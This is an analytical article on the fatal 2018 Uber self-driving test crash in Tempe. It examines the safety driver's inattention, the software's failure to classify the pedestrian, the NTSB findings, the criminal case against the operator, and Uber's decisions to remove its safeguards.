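# Safety driver inattention in the 2018 Uber self-driving crash in Tempe

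## The crash and the operator's job

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. No self-driving car had killed a pedestrian before. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was sitting in the driver's seat. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake, a job the industry calls safety driver and Uber called vehicle operator. For about five of the six seconds before the impact, Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console.

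The most detailed public account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. The agency names a probable cause and contributing factors but does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

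### Uber's test programme

Uber began in 2009 as a ride-hailing company. In 2015 it set up the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), headquartered in Pittsburgh, to build a self-driving car. *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), Lauren Smiley's Wired feature on Vasquez and the aftermath of the crash, describes a company in a hurry. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, believed that human drivers could never compete with robotaxis on cost, and Uber was well behind Google in building them. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to get a testing permit. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which did not require one.

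By March 2018 the Tempe centre had 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors, and its shifts ran from 5:00 a.m. until 3:30 a.m. the next day. The cars were Volvo XC90s to which Uber had added radar, cameras, computers and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. This equipment and Uber's software made up the automated driving system (ADS), which did all the driving once the operator switched it on.

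Autonomous mode would switch on only along routes that Uber had mapped in advance. Uber also capped the speed at 45 mph and kept the cars off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but it allowed them to drive at night. The route on the night of the crash was an 11.2-mile loop that included downtown Tempe. The fleet had already driven it about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had done it 73 times. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, she had spent 152 hours supervising the car in autonomous mode.

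### What the operator had to do

With the ADS engaged, the car changed lanes, overtook, turned and stopped at traffic lights by itself. Uber's procedures required the operator to watch the road and the behaviour of the ADS, keep her hands hovering above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake pedal, report unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. She could return the car to manual driving at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob on the console.

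Uber told NTSB investigators that the hovering was meant to promote vigilance and allow a fast takeover. Operators had to hold the posture for a long time. Company rules recommended a break every two and a half hours but required one only after four and a half hours of continuous driving.

The tablet sat in the middle of the dashboard, over the Volvo's own screen. The operator could use it to "tag" something of interest outside (such as a stopped school bus), an odd action by the automated driving system, or an equipment problem in the car. Each tag took one or two taps. Until autumn 2017, a second operator in the passenger seat logged these on a laptop. When Uber moved to one operator per car, the person whose main duty was to watch the road also had to look away occasionally to tap the screen.

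If a sensor failed or the car was about to leave the mapped area, the ADS sounded an alert and returned control to the operator. This happened once on the night of the crash, a little over nineteen minutes before the impact. Vasquez took manual control three seconds after the alert, tagged the event, and switched the ADS back on ten seconds later. Nothing on the tablet needed her attention for the rest of the trip.

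The ADS gave no alert for a road hazard it failed to recognise, and even when it did recognise an emergency, it gave no alert for the first second, while it suppressed braking. The operator had to see the danger herself and judge that the car was not going to deal with it, because Uber expected her to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, not when the software had merely misread something. Her three-second response earlier that night was prompted by an alarm, so it is weak evidence about how she would have handled Herzberg.

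### Hiring, training, pay and the phone ban

Uber's test cars were too light to require a commercial licence, so their operators did not need to be professional drivers. Applicants had to be at least 21, with three years of driving experience, or one year if they were 23 or older. Uber accepted up to three minor traffic violations in the previous three years, but no major ones in that period and no serious ones, such as drunk driving, in the previous seven years. It also interviewed applicants, ran a criminal background check and gave them a written test of driving knowledge. Vasquez had spent most of the preceding five years moderating online content for several contractors, and had driven part-time for Uber's ordinary ride service. Her record showed four traffic violations in ten years, the latest for speeding in April 2016, and no reportable crashes.

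Training lasted at least three weeks and began with classroom sessions on company policy and practice in driving the test car manually. Recruits then went to a closed course in Pittsburgh, where they learned to run the ADS and drove through staged hazards with motorised dummies as pedestrians. Some dummies used crosswalks and others jaywalked. Wired reports that trainers also programmed the cars to make mistakes that the recruits had to catch, and that those who slipped up were out of the program by the end of the week. After a written test and a driving test, the remaining recruits went home to work on public roads beside a mentor, who decided whether they were ready.

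Vasquez did all this in July 2017 and switched to working alone on 25 October. The NTSB later ruled out inexperience and ignorance of how the ADS worked as factors in the crash.

Uber had good reason to run the jaywalking drills. Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block while the ADS was driving. Uber taught its operators to expect jaywalkers but had not designed the software to account for them.

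The job paid about $20 to $24 an hour, which Wired calls a solidly middle-class wage for the area, with full benefits and free catered meals. Some of Vasquez's colleagues were buying houses. She worked four nights a week, Friday to Monday, normally from 4 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. Uber gave her a bonus for the last quarter of 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measures how closely someone watches the road.

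Uber's policy barred drivers from using a hand-held device while driving a test car, and from texting or dialling even while stopped in traffic. They could use a mounted, hands-free device for official purposes such as navigation. Uber's disciplinary code put any physical use of a phone at the wheel in its most serious category, alongside drugs and alcohol, and the penalty was dismissal. Posters next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe read "It can wait".

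Trainers went over the phone rule in Vasquez's first weeks, but it was one item in a longer policy booklet. The NTSB found no record that she had signed for it separately, though she had signed a general promise to follow the programme's policies. It would be hard to argue from this that she did not know the rule.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of the evening, nearing the end of it, northbound in the right-hand lane. The road was dry and lit by street lights. Herzberg was walking from the central median towards the right-hand kerb, so she moved from left to right as seen from the driver's seat. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on. Signs on the median directed people to use it, but a brick pattern in the median looked much like a footpath.

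The ADS recorded what its sensors detected, how its software labelled each object, and where the software predicted the object would go. The NTSB reconstructed the following sequence from those records.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Label given to Herzberg | Predicted path, and what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
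| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; ADS plans to pass on the right |
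| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; ADS starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel, which disengages the ADS |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. Herzberg died at the scene. The car had slowed in the last seconds mostly because the ADS was preparing for a planned right turn at the next junction, not because it was reacting to her.

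The sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away and tracked her until the crash, but the software failed to predict where she was going. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it, and a "goal" that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was given the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary.

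Each time the software changed Herzberg's label, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. That left it with only one position, and it needed at least two to calculate her speed and direction. About a second of unbroken history would have shown her moving several feet sideways towards the car's lane. Because the software kept starting again from a single position, it treated her as a stationary object beside the car's path, which did not require braking.

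But the relabelling cannot be the whole explanation. The first bicycle label lasted from 2.6 seconds to 1.5 seconds before impact, longer than any label before it, and the software had some history to use for nearly all of that time. It still predicted that she would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. The assumed goal seems to have outweighed the evidence of her movement. The NTSB warns that path prediction drew on many more factors than its table contains, so the timings alone cannot establish why the software predicted the wrong path.

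The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it could have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross mid-block. It would have had to rely on her movement because the system assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

The error became dangerous 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. Because the software had labeled her "other", it treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three tenths of a second later, she was blocking that path and the ADS registered an emergency for the first time, with the car about 75 feet away.

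After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for jaywalkers. It then ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. In that simulation, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which suggests that the sensors were not at fault. Uber ran the test itself, and because the new version contained other changes, the result does not isolate the effect of either fix.

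### Levels of automation and the person in the seat

Many ordinary cars now have driver-assistance systems, such as adaptive cruise control, lane-keeping and automatic emergency braking. Even with several of these, the human is still the driver and is responsible for spotting hazards. An automated driving system (ADS) takes over the entire driving task, though it may do so only on certain roads or in certain weather. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, with assistance systems at Levels 0 to 2 and ADSs at Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, the human can stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no human help within the area and conditions it is designed for.

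The NTSB described Uber's system as Level 4 in "intent". The SAE standard assigns a level according to what the manufacturer designs the system to do, as the law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman point out in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023). Uber was designing a taxi that would need nobody at the wheel. During the tests, however, Uber made the safety driver responsible for preventing accidents. Widen and Koopman compare her position to that of someone driving a Tesla with a Level 2 system, who must stay vigilant at all times.

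Some critics call the car Level 3 instead. A Swinburne University commentary (2018), published two months after the crash, did so because Uber relied on the operator to step in at a moment's notice. It argued for banning Level 3 cars from open roads. Houck also classes the car as Level 3 in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post for the Arizona State Law Journal.

This looks like a misreading of the standard. The human in a production Level 3 car may read a book or watch a video until the car signals them to take over. The international rule for automated lane-keeping that Widen and Koopman cite then allows ten seconds to respond. Vasquez was not allowed to look away, and the only alert about Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

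The critics' underlying worry is still valid after the correction. Houck cites Koopman's observation that even a Level 3 car does not have to announce every fault, so people who have been told the car drives itself may still have to react instantly to some failures. This fairly describes the operator's position in Tempe.

The operator had the duties of a Level 2 driver, but the car left her much less to do than a Level 2 car would, because it also handled junctions, traffic lights and turns. Calling the car "Level 3" or "Level 4" misrepresents her role, because Level 3 suggests someone on call and Level 4 suggests a passenger.

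The NTSB defines automation complacency as a decline in performance that comes from inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The more reliable the automation, the more likely its overseer is to miss an occasional failure. Vigilance decrement is a related effect in which people get worse at detecting a rare signal the longer they watch for it. A long shift on a familiar loop creates the conditions for both.

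Not everyone accepts the word "complacency". The NTSB quotes one definition, from a NASA report, that includes "self-satisfaction", which sounds like a character flaw. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green calls the concept folk psychology that locates the fault inside the human's head. He writes instead of an inevitable loss of vigilance after 72 routine trips along the same route. The dispute is partly about vocabulary, but the choice of word also suggests who or what failed.

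There are three main accounts of why the supervision failed. One is that Vasquez neglected a duty she understood and could have carried out. This is closest to the NTSB's finding that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road while she was distracted by her phone. Another is that Uber removed safeguards, including the second operator and the Volvo's own automatic braking, and rarely checked what its operators were doing. The third is that people cannot stay alert for very rare events for hours, as the job required, however well they know the rules.

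## The case that the operator caused the crash

On this account, Vasquez caused the crash by not watching the road, the one task that mattered among those Uber gave her. It holds that she would probably have seen the woman who was killed if she had been looking up. The Tempe police and the prosecutors who charged Vasquez held this view outright, while the NTSB held a more careful version of it.

The NTSB's board adopted its findings on 19 November 2019 by three votes to none. It named the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was "visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell ...". It listed three contributing factors, all of them Uber's: inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures to address their automation complacency. The board traced all three to Uber's poor safety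 culture. Below these it listed two "further factors", which were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

### What the Board ruled out

The Board considered reasons other than not looking that could explain why the driver failed to notice the pedestrian. It ruled out lack of qualifications, exhaustion, drunkenness, confusion about what the car would do, and a failure of the car itself.

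Vasquez had a valid licence, considerable driving experience and training in how the ADS worked. To check for fatigue, investigators reconstructed her previous few days from interviews, phone records and Uber's files. She was off work from 14 to 16 March and had more than twelve hours available for sleep before her shift on the 17th. She got home from that shift at 3:15 a.m. on the day of the crash and had about seven hours available for sleep. She visited family in Tucson, 109 miles away, in the afternoon and started work at 7:30 p.m. She had been driving or supervising the car for about 45 minutes when the crash happened. Investigators found no relevant mechanical defect in the Volvo, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

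The evidence on impairment is weaker, because nobody tested Vasquez for alcohol or drugs. Ruling out impairment depends largely on the judgement of one Tempe officer, trained to recognise drug use, who examined her at the scene and saw no grounds for taking a blood sample. Uber's policy required a test after a crash, but her supervisor, who also came to the scene, never asked for one.

That leaves inattention, and the NTSB also had direct evidence of it from Uber's inward-facing camera. The operator spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier in the trip, on the same section of Mill Avenue, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB called this "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction".

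Ruling out other causes is less useful for explaining why the operator was inattentive. A rested, sober and well-trained operator can still stop watching the road. The finding on fatigue concerns sleep and does not cover automation complacency, which the Board treated separately.

### From duty to cause

The argument against Vasquez starts from what she knew. Uber's trainers had gone over the phone ban with her, and Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, wrote in a concurring statement that she knew about it. Her first account to investigators also suggests that she did. She told them she had put her personal phone in her purse before driving, which is where someone who knew the rule would put it. Arizona law separately forbids a person to view television images while driving, so an operator who had never opened Uber's policy booklet still had a reason to leave a programme alone. (Whether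 someone supervising a car that drives itself is "driving" under that statute is less obvious.)

She had also accepted the duty by completing the training and then working alone in the car for almost five months. She did not have to take every shift. Two days before the crash she called in sick with a headache, and in February 2018 Uber had reminded its supervisors that operators who felt too tired could go home without penalty. On this view, an operator who doubts that she can watch the road for an evening can skip the shift or go home. That is fair to expect of someone who is tired, but it is a lot to expect of someone who feels fine and merely finds the work dull.

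The claim that she was able to do the job is the part of the argument most open to attack, and the best evidence for it is the timing of the television stream. Her account began streaming a show at 9:16 p.m. The crash came at 9:58, after 39 minutes on public roads, so the stream seems to have started a few minutes before the car left Uber's premises. If she was watching it, she chose to do so before the drive could bore her, which does not look like attention fading over a long shift. It could still be a habit formed over dozens of uneventful laps, which is closer to what the Board means by complacency. Her lawyers say that she was only listening to the show, and if they are right, the start time is not evidence of where she was looking.

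Finally, Uber had made Vasquez the last safeguard. The company's engineers suppressed emergency braking for one second, partly to give the operator time to take over, and they designed the ADS not to brake hard if doing so would only make a crash less severe. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off. These decisions usually count against Uber, but they also increased her responsibility, because anyone crossing the road depended on her to see them. At the sentencing, the prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only" (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). This argument is strongest if Vasquez knew how little backup she had, and Uber's training did cover the system's limitations.

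All this would establish neglect, but the argument that the operator caused the crash also requires that watching the road would have changed the outcome. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. That finding depends on some contestable assumptions about reaction time.

### The police and the decision not to charge Uber

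The day after the crash, Tempe police chief Sylvia Moir told the San Francisco Chronicle that it would have been difficult to avoid whether a person or a computer was driving. By June 2018, her department had the streaming records and had studied the video from inside the car. It now called the crash "entirely avoidable", a phrase repeated in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, and faulted Vasquez for disregarding her assigned job of intervening in a hazardous situation.

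Green objects in *Death By Uber 1* that the police reconstruction, which found the crash avoidable, used data on people driving conventional cars and ignored evidence that people supervising self-driving cars respond more slowly. If so, the police showed at most that an alert driver in an ordinary car would have avoided hitting Herzberg. That is still relevant, since Uber hired Vasquez to be as alert as such a driver, but it does not show whether a typical supervisor would have avoided her.

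The case then went to the Yavapai County Attorney. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which would normally have handled it, had stepped aside because it had run a campaign against drunk driving with Uber in 2016. On 4 March 2019, the Yavapai office announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. The announcement leaves open whether the obstacle was the evidence or the difficulty of fitting a company's decisions to a criminal offence. The office sent the question of charging Vasquez back to Maricopa County and recommended that the police gather more evidence.

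Green notes that some people thought the decision had more to do with economics than with public safety. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, allege that Tempe, Arizona and Uber shared an interest in avoiding liability, and that the police let Uber's senior managers steer much of the investigation. These are advocates' claims. They give some reason to be wary of the police conclusion, but they do not explain why a prosecutor in another county would protect Uber.

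Green also writes that Uber escaped "any liability", which is too strong. The company escaped prosecution, but it reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash.

### The prosecution of Vasquez

On 27 August 2020 a Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Prosecutors announced the charge on 15 September, and she pleaded not guilty the same day. The court set a trial for February 2021, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Allister Adel, then the county attorney, presented the case as one of distracted driving, which she called "an issue of great importance in our community" in a statement quoted in Phoenix New Times' *Uber Backup Driver Indicted in 2018 Self-Driving Crash That Killed Woman*.

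The grand jury had to decide whether there was probable cause to believe that the operator's conduct was a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A police detective testified that the camera showed her looking towards her right knee at least 166 times. When asked whether the crash would have happened if she had not been watching television, he said it would have been easily avoided. *Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022), a letter to the prosecutors, reports his testimony and disputes most of it. It says that the phone near her knee was her work phone and that she was reading company messages on it.

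Kratter and Morrison also argued in their motion that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare Vasquez with someone driving an ordinary car, when the right comparison was with another person monitoring an automated one. This is a good point about the words "in the same situation", and it would help her a great deal if her attention had drifted, but much less if she had been watching a television programme. The legal test is what a reasonable supervisor would do, which may be better than what the average supervisor does, and a reasonable supervisor whose employer forbids phones at the wheel does not watch a show on one. Much of the criminal case therefore depended on what was on the screen.

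In response to the motion, prosecutors argued that Vasquez could present her account at trial and that they did not have to put every alternative theory before a grand jury. The case never went to trial, so no jury decided the question. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to a reduced charge of endangerment.

Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) records that Judge David Garbarino suspended the sentence and put the operator on supervised probation for three years. The conditions included paying restitution for the victims' economic losses and getting permission before leaving Arizona. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Morrison told the judge that Uber had failed to take steps of its own, and that with no second employee in the car a crash was a matter of "when". Rachel Mitchell, by then the county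 attorney, said the sentence was appropriate given the mitigating and aggravating factors.

The court left the offence "undesignated", which according to NHPR means a felony that it could reclassify as a misdemeanour if Vasquez completed her probation. Her three-year probation was due to end in late July 2026. Whether the court has formally discharged her is unconfirmed.

Vasquez's guilty plea does not settle whether she caused the crash, because endangerment, the offence she admitted, does not require causing a death. Under Arizona law, it means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, whether or not any harm follows. Negligent homicide, the original charge, means causing someone's death through criminal negligence, which is a gross failure to notice a serious risk. Recklessness is more blameworthy than criminal negligence because the person is aware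 of the risk and disregards it. Vasquez therefore formally admitted that she had knowingly taken a risk, while the prosecutors gave up the allegation that she had killed Herzberg. The plea supports the claim that she was reckless better than the claim that she caused the death, but it is weak evidence about either because it was part of a bargain made after nearly three years under indictment.

### Whether the Board contradicted itself

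Green mainly objects to the NTSB's conclusion that Vasquez was the probable cause, which he thinks directly contradicts the Board's own analysis. He considers that analysis largely competent and agrees with its emphasis on how badly people supervise automation.

The National Transportation Safety Board wrote that "humans are very poor at this task", referring to monitoring automation for failures, and described the operator's prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also found that Uber had not adequately recognised this risk or developed effective countermeasures, and that the company's safety culture had contributed to her distraction. If Uber gave her a job that people typically do badly, and she did it badly in the typical way, then naming her lapse as the cause seems arbitrary.

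Green explains the choice as bias. Safety agencies and laypeople alike, he argues, tend to attribute accidents to the person at the "sharp end", meaning whoever was in direct contact with the event when it went wrong. The people who designed the system are further away in time and harder to picture. He thinks the release of the video of Vasquez looking down made this worse by fixing attention on her. (The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish has made a related argument about misplaced blame in automated systems generally.)

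The Board held that weak management and complacency led to the operator's distraction, and that the distraction led to the crash. These claims do not contradict each other, because the distraction can be both a result of those problems and a cause of the crash. The remaining question is why the Board labeled the distraction the "probable cause" and said that Uber's failures only "contributed".

The NTSB's probable cause names only the operator's failure, partly because of convention. Federal law requires the Board to establish the cause or probable cause of the accidents it investigates. The Board usually gives that label to the failure that led most directly to the accident, and lists as contributing factors the conditions that made the failure more likely or removed a chance to catch it. The ranking therefore reflects how close something was to the crash more than how much it mattered,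 and the agency does not assign blame. Robert Sumwalt, then the Board's chairman, had just voted for this probable cause and evidently saw no conflict in calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber.

The rest of the report also counts against the charge that the agency was biased towards blaming Vasquez. Of its nineteen findings, two criticise Vasquez's conduct and eleven concern Uber's technology or management. All six recommendations went to Uber, the federal road-safety regulator, Arizona and an association of state motor-vehicle officials.

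Kratter and Morrison overstate this point when they say that the operator's conduct "barely cracked" the Board's top ten concerns. Her inattention appears as findings nine and ten, but the Board numbered its findings in the order of its analysis, not by importance. Finding two, for example, is that the ambulance and fire crews responded promptly.

Their argument is stronger on the phrase "probable cause", which has an unrelated meaning in criminal law, where it means enough evidence to justify a charge. The Board's finding did not meet that test and was not meant to. But people outside the agency can easily miss the distinction. NHPR told its audience that the Board had found her failure to be the "main cause" of the crash, although the Board had ranked causes by how close they were to the crash, not by their importance.

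Green's complaint still holds in a weaker form, because the convention left the Board some discretion. The Board had recently investigated two crashes involving cars with driver-assistance systems, in Williston, Florida, and Culver City, California. In both, it included the driver's overreliance on automation in the probable cause. In Tempe, it named only the phone in the probable cause and listed complacency among the contributing factors, as something Uber had failed to address. The difference is arguably justified because Vasquez was a trained employee working under an explicit phone ban, whereas the other two drivers were private motorists. But the Board's own analysis would have supported a finding that she was distracted because she had come to rely on the automation.

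## The case that Uber caused the crash

Vasquez's lapse was fatal because no other safeguard in the car was going to prevent the crash, and the case against Uber is that the company had disabled or neglected those safeguards. By March 2018, Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-installed system, which could brake for a pedestrian on its own, and had programmed its own software, which could also brake hard, to hold back in emergencies. It had also removed the second employee who used to sit beside the driver. A camera filmed whoever was at the wheel, but Uber's managers seldom looked at the video.

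### Two jobs become one

When Vasquez began training in the summer of 2017, every test car carried two people. The person in the driver's seat, called the pilot, watched everything the car did and took over if it did anything unsafe, such as running a red light or drifting out of its lane. The co-pilot followed the car's path on a laptop and noted odd behaviour. The two also talked about the road as they drove, though accounts differ on who called out what they saw. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, the co-pilot called out road signs, helped to navigate and talked to the base. According to Wired, the pilot named each cyclist or stop sign, and the co-pilot confirmed on the laptop that the software had detected it.

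In September and October 2017, after replacing the cars' laptops with dashboard tablets, Uber merged the jobs, so that one person did both the watching and the note-taking. Whenever the operator took control, two icons appeared on the tablet for ten seconds, and Uber asked the operator to press one, if possible, to record whether the moment had been hazardous. This gave the operator a reason to look at a screen just after the driving had gone wrong. One software engineer told Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees for a 2018 investigation, that the arrangement was like watching a phone 10 to 15 per cent of the time.

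The tablet itself did no harm on the night of the crash, since Vasquez did not touch it in the last nineteen minutes. The NTSB criticised the merger on two grounds, that it gave the operator more to do and that it removed a layer of redundancy. Only the loss of redundancy can have mattered to Herzberg. (Whether a second person would have saved her is a harder question than it looks.)

Uber's reasons for moving to one operator per car are in dispute. It told investigators that the change let it put more cars on the road, and that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. Some employees heard that the technology was getting better, while others heard that Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles. The self-driving unit was then spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Uber told Wired that cost was not a factor.

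That denial is hard to reconcile with the reason Uber gave the investigators. A company that halves the number of people in each car can run twice as many cars on the same payroll, and calling this expansion rather than saving makes little difference. The denial would make more sense if Uber was limited by how fast it could hire and train people rather than by what it paid them. Business Insider's sources describe something like this. They said the change instantly freed up drivers, so the company could log more miles without doubling its hiring.

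Better technology is the weakest explanation for the switch to lone drivers. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators in Tempe, told Wired that companies typically use a lone driver only with more mature versions of the software. He had to retrain the workforce in a hurry, and he said that all his colleagues in training were "very uneasy". This was about five months before the crash, and the trainers were the people best placed to judge.

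### Volvo's warning and brakes

The XC90's factory-installed City Safety system warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does nothing. The version in Uber's cars could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when an operator drove the car manually but shut off automatically whenever the ADS took over.

Uber and Volvo both told the NTSB that Volvo's City Safety and Uber's ADS were incompatible. Their radars worked on the same frequencies, so each was likely to misread the other's signals, and the Volvo's brake controller had no way to choose between conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo had enabled Uber to build the car this way. No federal standard required automatic emergency braking, so switching it off did not break any rule.

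The technical problem was real but solvable. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had moved its own radars to a different frequency and worked out with Volvo when each system should have priority. City Safety then stayed on while the ADS was driving. The NTSB fairly criticized Uber for having turned off City Safety's functions "without replacing their full capabilities". In *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019), testimony prepared for a Senate committee, the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, used this as his example of Uber's poor safety culture.

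Volvo simulated the crash to estimate what City Safety would have done. It varied Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed in 20 versions, and assumed that nobody in the car reacted. The simulated system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

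The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Real sensors might have done worse on a dark street with a woman in dark clothes pushing a bicycle. Volvo was also testing its own product. The result is hard to reconcile with the limits that the NTSB gives for City Safety elsewhere in its report. The system detects pedestrians and cyclists only at speeds up to 43 mph and can slow the car by at most 30 mph. The real car was going between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated brakes came on, so the system would have been at the edge of its range. Slowing the car by 30 mph would have left it at about 13 mph, but the simulation put it below 10.

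Physical tests support the general result, though not the exact figures. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the speed of the Tempe car, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment could avoid an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 37 mph. The evidence supports at least the NTSB's cautious conclusion that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

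Volvo's collision warning, like its automatic braking, could have made a difference. The only alert Vasquez received came 0.2 seconds before impact. Volvo's would have sounded more than two seconds earlier, while she was still looking down.

### The one-second delay

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The second quantity is called jerk, and passengers feel it as a jolt. The deceleration limit equals 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

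When the software detected an emergency, it began action suppression, withholding braking for one second or until the operator took over. During that time it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. If the danger remained after that second, the software calculated whether it could still avoid the collision within its two limits. If so, it braked up to those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

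A car at 45 mph covers 66 feet in a second, so waiting makes some avoidable collisions unavoidable, and once a collision was unavoidable, the software was not allowed to brake hard. Alerting the operator when the delay began would have partly remedied this, but the NTSB found that the operator got no alert at that point. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mistakenly reports that the software gave one.

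The limit on jerk was probably just as important as the delay, which has received most of the attention. The limit was 5 metres per second cubed, so the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking, but it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if Uber had removed the delay and let the software brake to soften the crash, but kept the jerk limit, the car would have hit Herzberg at a little over 30 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 metres per second cubed. With that limit and the same maximum deceleration, the calculation gives an impact speed of about 20 mph.

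Uber said it introduced action suppression because it was worried about false alarms, in which the ADS would detect a hazard that did not exist and brake or swerve violently. The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Business Insider's sources said that the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects and stopped the car, but an Uber spokesperson said that the cars stopped for actual branches, not for shadows. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system still under development. It objected to the combination of the delay, the rule against softening a crash and the lack of any backup.

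Some employees suspected another motive. In November 2017, according to Business Insider, a member of the product team circulated a document asking engineers to think about "rider-experience metrics" and allowing one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. The unit's leaders were also preparing a ride for Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and feared that he might close the programme. Two days after the document went out, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

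The timing suggests that Uber gave up emergency braking for the sake of a smooth ride, but does not establish it. In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, saying that emergency manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. Business Insider relied on anonymous employees for the rest of its account. It also reported that the car could not brake hard at all, whereas the NTSB, which had Uber's data and technical explanations, reported that the car could do so after a second if braking would prevent the crash.

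The date of the email is more damaging to Uber than the alleged motive. If Business Insider's report is correct, Uber's engineers decided in November 2017 to rely more heavily on the operator, within weeks of the company's decision to have only one in each car.

### Cameras that managers seldom checked

Each test car had a camera facing the driver's seat. Uber told investigators that managers checked the video at random for rule violations, but also that the checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. Uber could not document how often managers checked, because it kept a record only when they found something wrong. The checks caught some operators, including 18 who broke the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

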